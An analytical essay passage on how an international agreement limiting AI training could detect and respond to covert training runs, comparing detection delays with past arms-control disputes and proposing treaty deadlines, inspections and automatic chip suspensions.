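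**Chip counts** are the simplest way to deal with a report of missing chips, and inspectors could also install cameras to make sure the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because relatively few companies make advanced chips and an operator can spread one training run over many sites. A count can't show what the chips computed or, by itself, whether several sites, each below the limit, were used to train the same model. Daley treats a run split across companies or countries as a separate problem of accounting and attribution, since each operator might honestly report only its own share.

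**Interviews** are the most direct way to learn who is responsible. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Scher suggests that an employee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse by foreign inspectors, but this might frighten the employee into silence, as Saddam's presence did in Iraq. Scher therefore proposes confidential channels for informants, with asylum that extends to their families. Informants could be rewarded too. The American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Similar rewards for reporting covert training would bring in more true reports but also more fabricated ones, and polygraphs are too unreliable to tell them apart.

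On-site inspection can settle physical questions, such as whether a new building contains chips or whether unseen cables connect two clusters. It is much less useful for reconstructing past computation. If inspectors arrive after the operator has wiped the machines, they will find lawful hardware and no evidence of what it was used for, unless protected logs survive. The value of an inspection therefore depends on how quickly inspectors arrive, and an agreement would have to secure prompt access in advance.

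### Access and secrecy

Radars and reactors were easier to inspect than AI training in one respect, because much of the evidence was in the objects themselves. Anyone could see which way the Krasnoyarsk radar faced. At al-Kibar and in Iran, uranium particles remained years after the work had ended, and inspectors could sample them without learning much else. A deleted training run leaves no such residue, but investigators can repeat a computation from saved records, which they cannot do with a nuclear test. Good records might therefore settle an AI case faster than any of those disputes.

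Those records are also what operators most want to protect. An inspector could steal a copy of a model's weights, which isn't possible with a reactor. Daley describes research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe comparing missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, in which the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large computing cluster falls somewhere between them. It is conspicuous, but commercial services, intelligence analysis and military projects may all share it. Inspectors checking one training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

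Suspicion is hardest to resolve at sites that do lawful secret work. Suppose 90 percent of violators would refuse access after an alarm. If only 10 percent of innocent commercial operators would also refuse, violators are nine times as likely to refuse, and a refusal is strong evidence of a violation. If 60 percent of innocent military sites would refuse, violators are only 1.5 times as likely to do so, and a refusal is weak evidence. A state could therefore hide a prohibited training run at a military site, and an innocent military site might be unable to clear itself without revealing what it does.

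Software could examine the sensitive records and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Baker and colleagues point out that this reveals the least information, and that even a report of a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm. But "not compliant" alone would do little to persuade a sceptical government, because nobody could tell whether the cause was a violation, a missing log or a software fault. Investigators would then have to ask for more detail when the operator had the most reason to refuse.

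Daley wants such systems to be *filterable*, meaning that they would separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what information had left the site. No one has proven that this can work against a determined state. Even narrow reports may reveal more than intended when combined. A long series could show the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley fears a vicious circle in which states worried about spying restrict access, the restrictions increase doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads to demands for more access.

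The parties could ease the conflict by keeping their most secret work on separate clusters too small to exceed the limit within the period it covers. Inspectors there would mainly need to count the chips and check the outside connections, since several small clusters could otherwise train one large model together. They would not need to see the code or the data. This arrangement would not suit a military that wanted to use its largest clusters for secret work. The parties would have to settle that disagreement before signing, because an alarm at a large secret cluster might be impossible to resolve afterwards.

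## Adding up the delay for a suspected training run

Past disputes are the obvious place to start when estimating how long a finding on AI training might take.

| Case | First anomaly | Formal conclusion | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Sea tremor | 16 August 1997 | 4 November 1997 (not nuclear) | 80 days |
| North Korea's plutonium | July 1992 | 1 April 1993 | about 9 months |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | February 1985 | 1 year 7 months |
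| Iran, first inquiry | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 3 years 1 month |
| Lop Nur accusation | 22 June 2020 | 6 February 2026 | 5 years 7 months |
| Syria's reactor | 2005 | 9 June 2011 | about 6 years |
| Iran, second inquiry | 2019 | 12 June 2025 | about 6 years |
| 9M729 missile | 2008 at the earliest | July 2014 | up to 6 years |
| South Atlantic flash | 22 September 1979 | none | 47 years so far |

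The median is five years and seven months, but it isn't a reliable forecast, because the table lists well-known cases and disputes often become well known by dragging on. Questions that two governments settle quietly in a joint commission attract little attention, so the table probably makes the process look slower than it usually is. On the other hand, the table can't include violations that nobody noticed.

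The start and end dates are also partly a matter of choice. For Syria's reactor, the delay was about six years from the first signs at Deir ez-Zor to the IAEA Board's vote, but only weeks from the arrival of the photographs in spring 2007 to the point where American analysts were nearly certain. It is more useful to estimate each step separately and compare the total with the time available.

### How quickly evidence accumulates

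Corroboration is the easiest step to put into numbers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so analysts can treat a suspicion as a distance to cover:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Going from a 1 percent suspicion (log-odds of −4.6) to 95 percent confidence (log-odds of +2.9) requires a gain of about 7.5 units. If independent evidence adds half a unit a week, this takes about 15 weeks. Half a unit corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.65, which is rather weak evidence, but it has to be new every week.

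| Starting suspicion | Weeks to 50% | Weeks to 95% | Weeks to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 15.1 | 18.4 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 8.7 | 12.0 |

Nobody has measured the rate of half a unit a week, and the answer depends heavily on it. The 15 weeks become 30 at a quarter of a unit a week, and less than four at two units a week.

The 15 weeks are also only an average. Even when there is a violation, some weeks bring evidence against one. If the weekly evidence is normally distributed, about one real violation in ten would take more than 25 weeks to reach 95 percent.

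Real evidence arrives even more unevenly. At Sverdlovsk, two visits settled a question that had been open for thirteen years. At a data centre, one successful re-run of declared work could settle more than months of power readings.

### The time available

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much time a government would have. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes. The leader stays frozen until it discovers this and restarts its own programme. It keeps its lead only if

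detection delay + implementation delay < follower's catch-up time

The detection delay includes everything up to the finding, and the implementation delay is the time the leader needs to restart. The catch-up time acts as the response window. (If the pause is due to end before the response is ready, the leader restarts on schedule, and the time left in the pause replaces the two delays.)

A follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying. As it closes in on a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. If u is the ratio of copied progress to original progress when the leader stops, and the follower was keeping pace until then, a simplified version of the model gives

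catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With u at 3.9, meaning that copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress, the ratio is 2.

The longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower that cheats needs to catch up. In the model, each country's computing power doubles every six months even while its AI does not improve, so a follower that cheats later starts with more computing power to close the same gap.

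| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

An outside observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change over those two years, although the leader would have lost more than half of its time to respond.

### A worked case

Suppose the follower starts a covert training run and a monitor raises an alarm after one day. Triage takes a week, corroboration two months, legal interpretation one month, the political decision two months and the response one month. The total is about 6.3 months.

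At the start of the pause, this process would finish 5.7 months before the follower caught up. After one year, the margin would be 2.3 months, and after two years the process would finish about two weeks too late. If we interpolate between Gan's figures, the process becomes too slow around month 22.

The next table changes one step at a time and shows the last month of the pause in which the whole process would still be fast enough.

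| Step | Assumed length | Last month if halved | Last month if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 1 day | 22 | 22 |
| Triage | 1 week | 22 | 21 |
| Corroboration | 2 months | 26 | 13 |
| Legal interpretation | 1 month | 24 | 17 |
| Political decision | 2 months | 26 | 13 |
| Response | 1 month | 24 | 17 |

Corroboration and the political decision matter most because they take the longest. A sensor that raised the alarm in a minute instead of a day would save only a day, though a sensor that missed the run would invalidate the whole calculation. Governments could also save up to a month by having lawyers work on the treaty text while analysts gather evidence.

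The political decision seems the more likely of the two long steps to overrun. The IAEA Board waited 22 months after it knew the essential facts about Iran. A similar wait here would stretch the process to more than two years, and speeding up the other steps could not offset it. The two-month estimate for corroboration is also optimistic. Analysts gathering half a unit of evidence a week could reach 95 percent confidence in that time only if they were already about 20 percent confident after triage. Starting from 1 percent, they would need about three and a half months, which would raise the total to 7.7 months.

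Even so, the worked case is faster than every completed case in the opening table except the Kara Sea tremor. If the finding took nine months, as it did for North Korea, and the response took another month, the process would be fast enough only for about the first seven months of the pause.

### How far to trust the model

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked out how much copying would make the two consistent. Nobody has measured how much of one country's AI progress comes from another's.

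The result changes a great deal if the follower relies less on copying. A follower that is six months behind but does all its own research, with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months if it started cheating when the pause began, and in 2.4 months if it started a year later. The process in the worked case would then be too slow from the first day of the pause. If the two countries are equally capable when they pause, a cheater is ahead at once, so what matters is how long it would take to gain a decisive lead. If a decisive lead is 12 months' progress, a cheater would need 7.0 months to gain it starting one year into the pause, and 3.9 months starting two years in.

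The model may also be too pessimistic, because it treats being overtaken as defeat. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and the leader doesn't respond until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 40. Missing the deadline is disastrous only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

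The leader might not respond at all, since restarting means joining a dangerous race. Gan's main example uses fairly mild risks. In the more frightening scenario behind the model, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and at first the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement then works from about month 6 to month 10.

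The model's most important omission for a suspected training run is ambiguity. Every finding in the model is public and true, so a government never has to wonder whether an alarm came from a covert run or an unusual lawful workload. Gan lists false findings among the matters that need a richer model.

The example's payoffs give some idea of how much this matters. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. A mistaken restart that set off a race would therefore cost the leader 1.5, while failing to answer a real violation would cost it 0.4. The threshold rule applied to al-Kibar then gives

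1.5 / (1.5 + 0.4) = 79 percent

With these payoffs, the leader should be about 79 percent sure before restarting. At half a unit of evidence a week, going from 1 percent to 79 percent would take almost 12 weeks. Gan's model doesn't include this delay, because in the model a finding settles the question as soon as it arrives.

### Deterrence without near-certain detection

Gan also makes a point that should reassure anyone worried by these delays. An agreement can hold even if the leader would probably not catch a cheater in time. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 in the example, and one that is caught gets 1.0. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating stops being worthwhile when

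1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) ≤ 2.5

q is about 32 percent. At the start of the pause, monitoring would be enough if it produced a finding once every 31 months on average.

This describes incentives, and a government might still cheat because it misjudged the odds or valued a lead more than the model assumes. If it did, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most either country would pay for in the example.

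False findings weaken deterrence too. If a country that complied had a 10 percent chance of a false finding that led to a race, compliance would be worth only 2.35. Deterrence would then require a 39 percent chance of catching a cheater, up from 32 percent.

The finding process also leaves less time for an alarm to arrive. The worked case assumes that the alarm will certainly come within a day. If alarms instead came at random, and the countries paid for the most monitoring they would accept, they would need 6.9 months to have a 32 percent chance of an alarm. But the steps after the alarm take 6.2 of the original 12 months, which leaves 5.8 for the alarm to arrive, so the agreement would fail from the start. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would work for about eight months.

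### Hidden projects in *AI 2040: Plan A*

Other estimates suggest a cheater would need far longer. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

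According to the more detailed estimate from AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario, quoted by a reader commenting on a follow-up, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, before allowing for later detection. The United States might still have plenty of suspicious signs but be unable to prove a violation.

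*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reaches a roughly similar number using a different method. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, public information links 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and according to the survey, even a site with the power of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal.

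In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. AI Futures Project staff explained in a discussion of the scenario that the world has about 200 million at the time, half of them used for AI research. The project therefore has a two-hundredth of the computing power used for research elsewhere. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same pattern held for a 200-fold cut, progress would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. The decade in the scenario is shorter than this suggests, presumably because a hidden project could also use ideas that others publish.

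A decade and Gan's 12 months are less contradictory than they look. The follower in Gan's model is also weak, with research of its own equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. But it only has to reach the level where the leader stopped, and it can copy much of the leader's work. The hidden project in *Plan A* has to go well beyond anything its rivals have built.

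Another difference is that Gan's follower keeps doubling its computing power, whereas in *Plan A* auditors at the chip factories make sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows. If a cheater had only a fixed stock of hidden chips, the catch-up time would stay above 12 months however long the pause lasted, and the 6.3-month process would always be fast enough. Controlling the supply of new chips could therefore do more to ensure a timely finding than speeding up any single step.

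That protection would not work against a government that secretly misused its declared data centres. AI Futures Project acknowledges researcher Tom Davidson's criticism that the scenario's growing stock of restricted chips is "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down. In that case, the time available would be closer to Gan's estimate, or shorter.

The decade estimate is uncertain. Members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects, and the group wants more research on them. Several readers objected that someone might discover a much more efficient way to train AI, after which a small hidden cluster could be enough. If the decade estimate is right, even a delay as long as the one before the Lop Nur accusation would leave several years to respond. But a small project would give off fewer signals, so the first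 anomaly might take years to appear instead of a day.

### Which steps AI could shorten

AI can already help with triage. Allison and Herzog report that the test ban organisation uses machine learning on seismic, sound and radioactivity data to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear explosions. The IAEA is applying AI to its remote monitoring and inspections, and national intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade, shipping and financial records for illicit purchases. Similar tools could compare a data centre's alarm with its logs, power use and chip deliveries in minutes.

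Corroboration could also become faster, though probably by less. AI could search old records for evidence that a human team would take months to find, and translate and compare documents as they arrive. But it could not make a suspected state admit inspectors. Mulligan expects AI to make technical intelligence cheap to collect, but also to flood analysts with noise and disinformation. Analysts would then have more false alarms and forged evidence to check.

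The AI Futures Project hopes for two bigger advances: reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can inspect secret work without revealing it. In its scenario, these make governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Either would greatly speed up corroboration if it worked, but an agreement signed in the next few years could not rely on either.

Agencies may also be slow to adopt the tools they have. Allison and Herzog warn that promising software can sit unused for years while officials test it and argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. The other parties also have to be persuaded of an AI tool's conclusion. If each government relied on its own system and the systems reached different conclusions, officials would have to resolve that difference before returning to the original dispute.

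AI could draft a legal analysis in an afternoon, citing every relevant clause and precedent. That would help most when the treaty text is clear. If the text is vague, as it was on dual-purpose radars, a quick draft would set out the disagreement without resolving it.

The political decision is the hardest step to speed up, and it could plausibly be delayed by the wait for leaders' attention. A reader of the AI Futures Project scenario imagined how an American AI safety agency might handle a worrying new training method from India. The agency has 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. By the time its talks with Indian regulators make progress, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Two more months pass before the agency calls the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East. The reader granted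 that the agency would have good AI assistants, but doubted that they would fix such dysfunction.

Suppose AI cut triage to a day and halved the time for corroboration and legal interpretation. The worked case would then take 4.6 months instead of 6.3, which would be fast enough until about month 30 of the pause. If AI made every step before the political decision instantaneous, the decision and the response would still take three months. Against a rival with equal computing power, a three-month delay would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

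## Agreeing deadlines and automatic consequences in advance

Governments find it hard to hurry a political decision once a dispute has begun, because each of them can already see whom it would hurt. They can settle part of it earlier, while they are negotiating the agreement and nobody stands accused. To do so, they write *triggers* into the text, conditions that oblige a party or body to take a stated step. Existing treaties use four main devices:

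- A time limit obliges the accused state to answer a question or open a site by a fixed hour.
- Reversed voting lets a step go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.
- A duty to prove compliance makes the accused state responsible for removing the doubt.
- An automatic consequence takes effect when a deadline passes, with no further decision.

Reversed voting matters most when many members would rather not take sides. Suppose 15 members of a 41-member council support an inspection, 12 oppose it and 14 abstain. If approving the inspection requires a majority of all members (21 votes), it does not go ahead. If stopping it requires three-quarters of all members (31 votes), the inspection goes ahead.

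### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

A *challenge inspection* is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member may request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Members should first try to clear up doubts by asking the other state questions, which it must answer within ten days, but they can request an inspection without doing so.

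The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if 31 members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision. Under the treaty's annex on verification, the accused state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum notice, they get access no more than five days after the notice is given.

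The accused state must "make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". It may cover secret equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, but if it limits access, it must try to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts. The inspectors' report also describes how much access and cooperation they received.

No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. The United States has accused other members of violations without requesting one. To request one, the accuser has to hand over some of its evidence, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. An inspection that finds nothing would also weaken a charge that might be true. Shorter deadlines would not remove any of these reasons for holding back.

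*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that an American-led coalition should have requested such an inspection in April 2018. The coalition instead bombed Syrian sites on 14 April, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. If it had requested an inspection straight after the attack, the treaty's timetable could have put inspectors inside a suspected site at about the time of the air strikes. Syria might have refused or removed the evidence, but other governments could have learned something from either response.

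### On-site inspections under the test ban treaty

The nuclear test ban treaty makes an inspection harder to start. Under the text published by the CTBTO, a state asked directly about a suspicious event has 48 hours to answer. If another state requests an inspection, the accused state has 72 hours to explain the event. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval requires 30 votes. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

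After approval, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. But drilling, the most intrusive step, needs a new majority vote in favour.

An accused state can therefore avoid an inspection if 22 members oppose it or abstain. Under the chemical treaty, 31 members would have to vote to stop the inspection. Making inspections harder to approve may have helped settle an argument over evidence. According to FAS's *Article IV*, an analysis of the test-ban treaty, some negotiators objected to inspection requests based on national technical means because a few countries had far better satellites and sensors than the rest. The treaty allows such evidence, but a country with good satellites still has to persuade many others. Since the treaty is not in force, nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute.

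### The 24-day limit in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers set a limit on arguments over access to undeclared sites. The IAEA would first ask Iran for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy it, the Agency could request access, and a clock would start:

14 days for Iran and the Agency to agree + 7 days for a joint commission to decide + 3 days for Iran to comply = 24 days

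The commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia and China. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could prevail without Russia or China.

Critics argued that 24 days gave Iran time to clean a site, while supporters replied that traces of uranium would survive. The supporters were largely right about uranium, as the particles found at al-Kibar showed, but the critics' argument was stronger for weapons work that uses no nuclear material. An AI operator can wipe its machines in hours, so 24 days would be far too long for AI training unless someone else held protected logs.

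There is no public record of the clock running out. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had four votes, one short of the required five. In 2020, Iran kept inspectors out of two old sites for about seven months.

### Snapback

The deal also had an automatic consequence. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 provided for lifting UN sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the deal could start a 30-day countdown by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto, which usually protects an accused state, would bring the sanctions back.

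The United States tried to use this "snapback" in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and most governments carried on as if the sanctions had not returned.

Britain, France and Germany tried again on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions by up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran and the IAEA agreed on 9 September on a process for resuming inspections, but the three governments did not think this was enough. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes but needed nine. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received only four. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September,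 GMT.

Iran, Russia and China call the move invalid. They argue that the three European governments had broken their commitments by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023, and had not properly followed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans reply that Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits and that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020. The Europeans seem to have the better reading of the resolution, which required only that a participant *believe* there had been significant non-performance. But the deal called for good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure first, and it named no court to decide whether the Europeans had made those efforts.

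The disagreement continued in September 2026, when Russia told the Council that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia and China had resisted a related effort a week earlier, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

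Reversed voting restored the sanctions, but not the means of monitoring them. The sanctions came with a panel of experts to report violations, whose members the Council had to appoint by consensus. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council never appointed them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) notes that Russia had vetoed a similar panel on North Korea in 2024, after that panel documented Russian violations. For an automatic penalty to work, the staff and money for monitoring it must also continue by default.

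Only the last 30 days of snapback were automatic. Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, and the Europeans waited more than six years to start the countdown. They did so 51 days before their right to use snapback was due to expire.

| Device | Main deadline | Votes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Access within 108 hours of arrival | 31 of 41 to stop it | No known request |
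| Test ban inspection | Arrival within 6 days of request | 30 of 51 to start it | Treaty not in force |
| Iran deal access | 24 days from request | 5 of 8 to require access | No known case that ran to the end |
| Snapback | 30 days from notification | 9 of 15, and no veto, to stop it | Used in 2025; validity disputed |

### A draft agreement on AI, and its veto

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put large groups of AI chips under continuous monitoring.

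Under the draft, a party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical treaty allows. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. Officials can watch the site during those hours and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

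But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and it starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so the 24 hours might never begin. The procedure would work much better against a third country that both powers suspected.

The same veto weakens one of the draft's best provisions. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about what some chips are doing, their owner must switch them off. The owner has to prove compliance, and the shutdown follows automatically if it can't, so no one has to prove a violation. But each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including those about its own chips.

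The argument for the veto is serious. Neither power is likely to sign an agreement that lets others send inspectors into its military sites at will. The draft also gives each power other ways to check, such as inspectors at declared data centres and full access to the technical body's information. But the veto matters most at a suspected secret site, which ordinary monitoring does not cover.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A finding would presumably need consensus too, so an accused power could block it.

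A country may take protective action by itself without waiting for the Council, if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. It must publicly explain the action's purpose and the conditions for stopping. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a qualifying action as aggression. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the country that acted could probably veto any criticism. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that countries will wait for a ruling before acting. In a dispute between the two founding powers, the Council might never rule, and the party with suspicions would have few options between complaining and sabotage.

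One remedy would be to drop the vote and keep the limit of 20. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without a council's permission. Those inspections covered only declared bases, so extending the right to suspected secret sites would still be a large concession.

### Acting while the evidence is ambiguous

Baker and colleagues propose responses that do not depend on a finding. One is a *focused investigation*, which concentrates checks on the suspected site. These checks burden the operator, which gives operators a reason to keep good records. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand a *precautionary pause*, in which some or all of the accused party's AI computing stops while the inquiry continues.

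They also suggest *partial penalties*, either a fraction of the normal penalty or the full penalty imposed with some probability, to stop a state from hiding a serious violation in a series of ambiguous incidents. Suppose a state is involved in five incidents, each 40 percent likely to be deliberate. A rule that applies only when the probability exceeds 80 percent would never lead to a penalty. If each incident instead brought 40 percent of the full penalty, the total would be twice the full penalty.

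On those figures, though, three of the five incidents would be innocent on average. Partial penalties are easier to justify for faults that an honest operator can avoid, such as missing a deadline or deleting logs. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so governments would not have to decide what the refusal was hiding.

### A thirty-day procedure for an unexplained alarm

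The following procedure combines these ideas, using illustrative times. The clock starts when a site's monitor has raised an alarm on two consecutive days and no declared job obviously explains the alarms.

| Deadline | Step | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Operator stops deleting records | Counts as a breach of procedure |
| Hour 24 | Operator matches the alarm to a declared job and hands over logs | Inspection notice goes out at once |
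| Hour 72 | Verifier finishes re-running a random sample of the job | Inspection notice goes out |
| 24 hours after notice | Inspectors enter | Suspect chips go off immediately |
| Day 7 | Inspectors explain the alarm | Suspect chips go off |
| Day 21 | Technical panel reports the facts | Suspension ends, unless the operator withheld access or records |
| Day 30 | Penalties for any breach take effect | Governments may respond separately |

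The inspection would go ahead unless a council of eleven states voted to stop it within 12 hours of the notice. The accuser and the accused would not vote, and stopping the inspection would take seven of the other nine votes.

The suspension is reversible, since the operator could switch the chips back on as soon as it explained the alarm. Inspectors can also check fairly easily that the chips are off, because they then use no power.

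Penalties for breaches of procedure would be automatic. For example, an operator with missing records might receive no new chips until it handed them over, and face twice as many random checks for a year. Governments would still have to decide whether someone had carried out a forbidden training run, because that involves judging technical evidence and interpreting the treaty. Daley suggests that the parties define a significant breach in advance and agree on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection followed by a suspension of market access.

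Whether seven days is fast enough depends on the size of the site:

longest safe delay = (training limit − unexplained operations so far) ÷ site's top speed

The example site with 10,000 A100 chips can perform about 2.7 × 10²³ operations a day. A covert run that began two days before the clock started would have completed about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations by day 7. That is roughly a quarter of the 10²⁵ limit assumed earlier, so the procedure would stop the run in time.

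A site with 100,000 H100 chips could reach the same limit in about 28 hours at top speed, before a second daily alarm confirmed the first. It could pass the lower limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in under three hours. No inquiry could work that fast, so the restriction at such a site has to be in place before the alarm. One option in the draft is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. The operator would get faster connections only for a job that inspectors had already approved. This works only if training continues to need much faster connections than inference does.

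### False alarms

Requiring two alarms in a row removes most random errors, so the main problem is lawful work that resembles training. Suppose 20 such jobs a year trigger the agreed deadlines. If logs and re-runs explain 90 percent of them, the other two lead to inspections. If inspectors can explain three-quarters of those, there is one wrongful suspension every two years on average.

At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, switching off 10,000 chips for 14 days would cost about $6.7 million. If failing to stop a real covert run would cause $1 billion in harm, the rule used for al-Kibar puts the threshold for suspension at a probability of less than 1 percent that the run is real. Under Gan's payoffs, the leader needed to be about 79 percent certain before restarting its own programme. Suspension is therefore a good candidate for automatic action, unlike restarting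 a race.

The rental price leaves out the harm to customers who depend on the site. A shared fund could compensate cleared operators, and the agreement could require operators to arrange backup capacity for essential services.

A fault in the monitoring software is more dangerous, because it could set off alarms at hundreds of sites at once. The agreement could require a council vote before more than ten sites are shut down at the same time. A cheater might then try to trigger alarms at eleven sites to avoid an automatic shutdown, so inspections should continue while the council votes.

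### Repeated accusations

A government could use the procedure to disrupt a rival or study its data centres. Alarms from jointly owned sensors are harder to misuse in this way, because no government chooses when they happen. The number of accusations based on secret intelligence needs a limit. Twenty inspections a year, each lasting the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, would put inspectors on a country's sites for 70 days of the year.

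Under this design, an accusation would lead only to an inspection. The chips would be shut down if the operator refused entry or the inspectors found an anomaly they could not explain. The accuser could therefore cause little disruption with a baseless accusation, though it might still learn something from the inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council consider whether a state that abused the challenge inspection procedure should pay some of the costs. That penalty should apply only to abuse. If accusers had to pay whenever inspectors found nothing, they would hesitate to make reasonable requests, and states already seem reluctant to use challenge inspections. A better rule would return an inspection to the accuser's yearly allowance when its evidence was sound, even if the explanation turned out to be innocent.

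### Staged compliance

Iran's dealings with the IAEA's Board show how a state can delay a finding by cooperating a little at a time. An AI operator could do the same by stopping a covert run just before each suspension. If the 10,000-chip site ran in secret for six days after each of six alarms, it would perform about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, almost the whole limit, without reaching the day-7 suspension.

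To prevent this, the clock should not restart when the operator gives a partial answer. The verifier should also count unexplained computing as training until the operator accounts for it, and add it up across incidents. If suspension became immediate once that total reached half the limit, the operator in the example would lose its chips early in the fourth incident.

This rule would be hard on an honest operator with poor records. Scher and colleagues are harsher in their draft, where they presume that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. Counting the operations is enough to protect the limit, so nobody has to guess the operator's motive.

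### Refusal by a great power

The procedure can establish a refusal within two days of the alarm if the operator withholds its logs, or within about four if it hands them over and then bars the inspectors. That would save a lot of time, as North Korea's refusal did in 1993. But the procedure cannot force the United States or China to admit inspectors or switch off chips, and a refusal at a secret military site would still be weak evidence of training.

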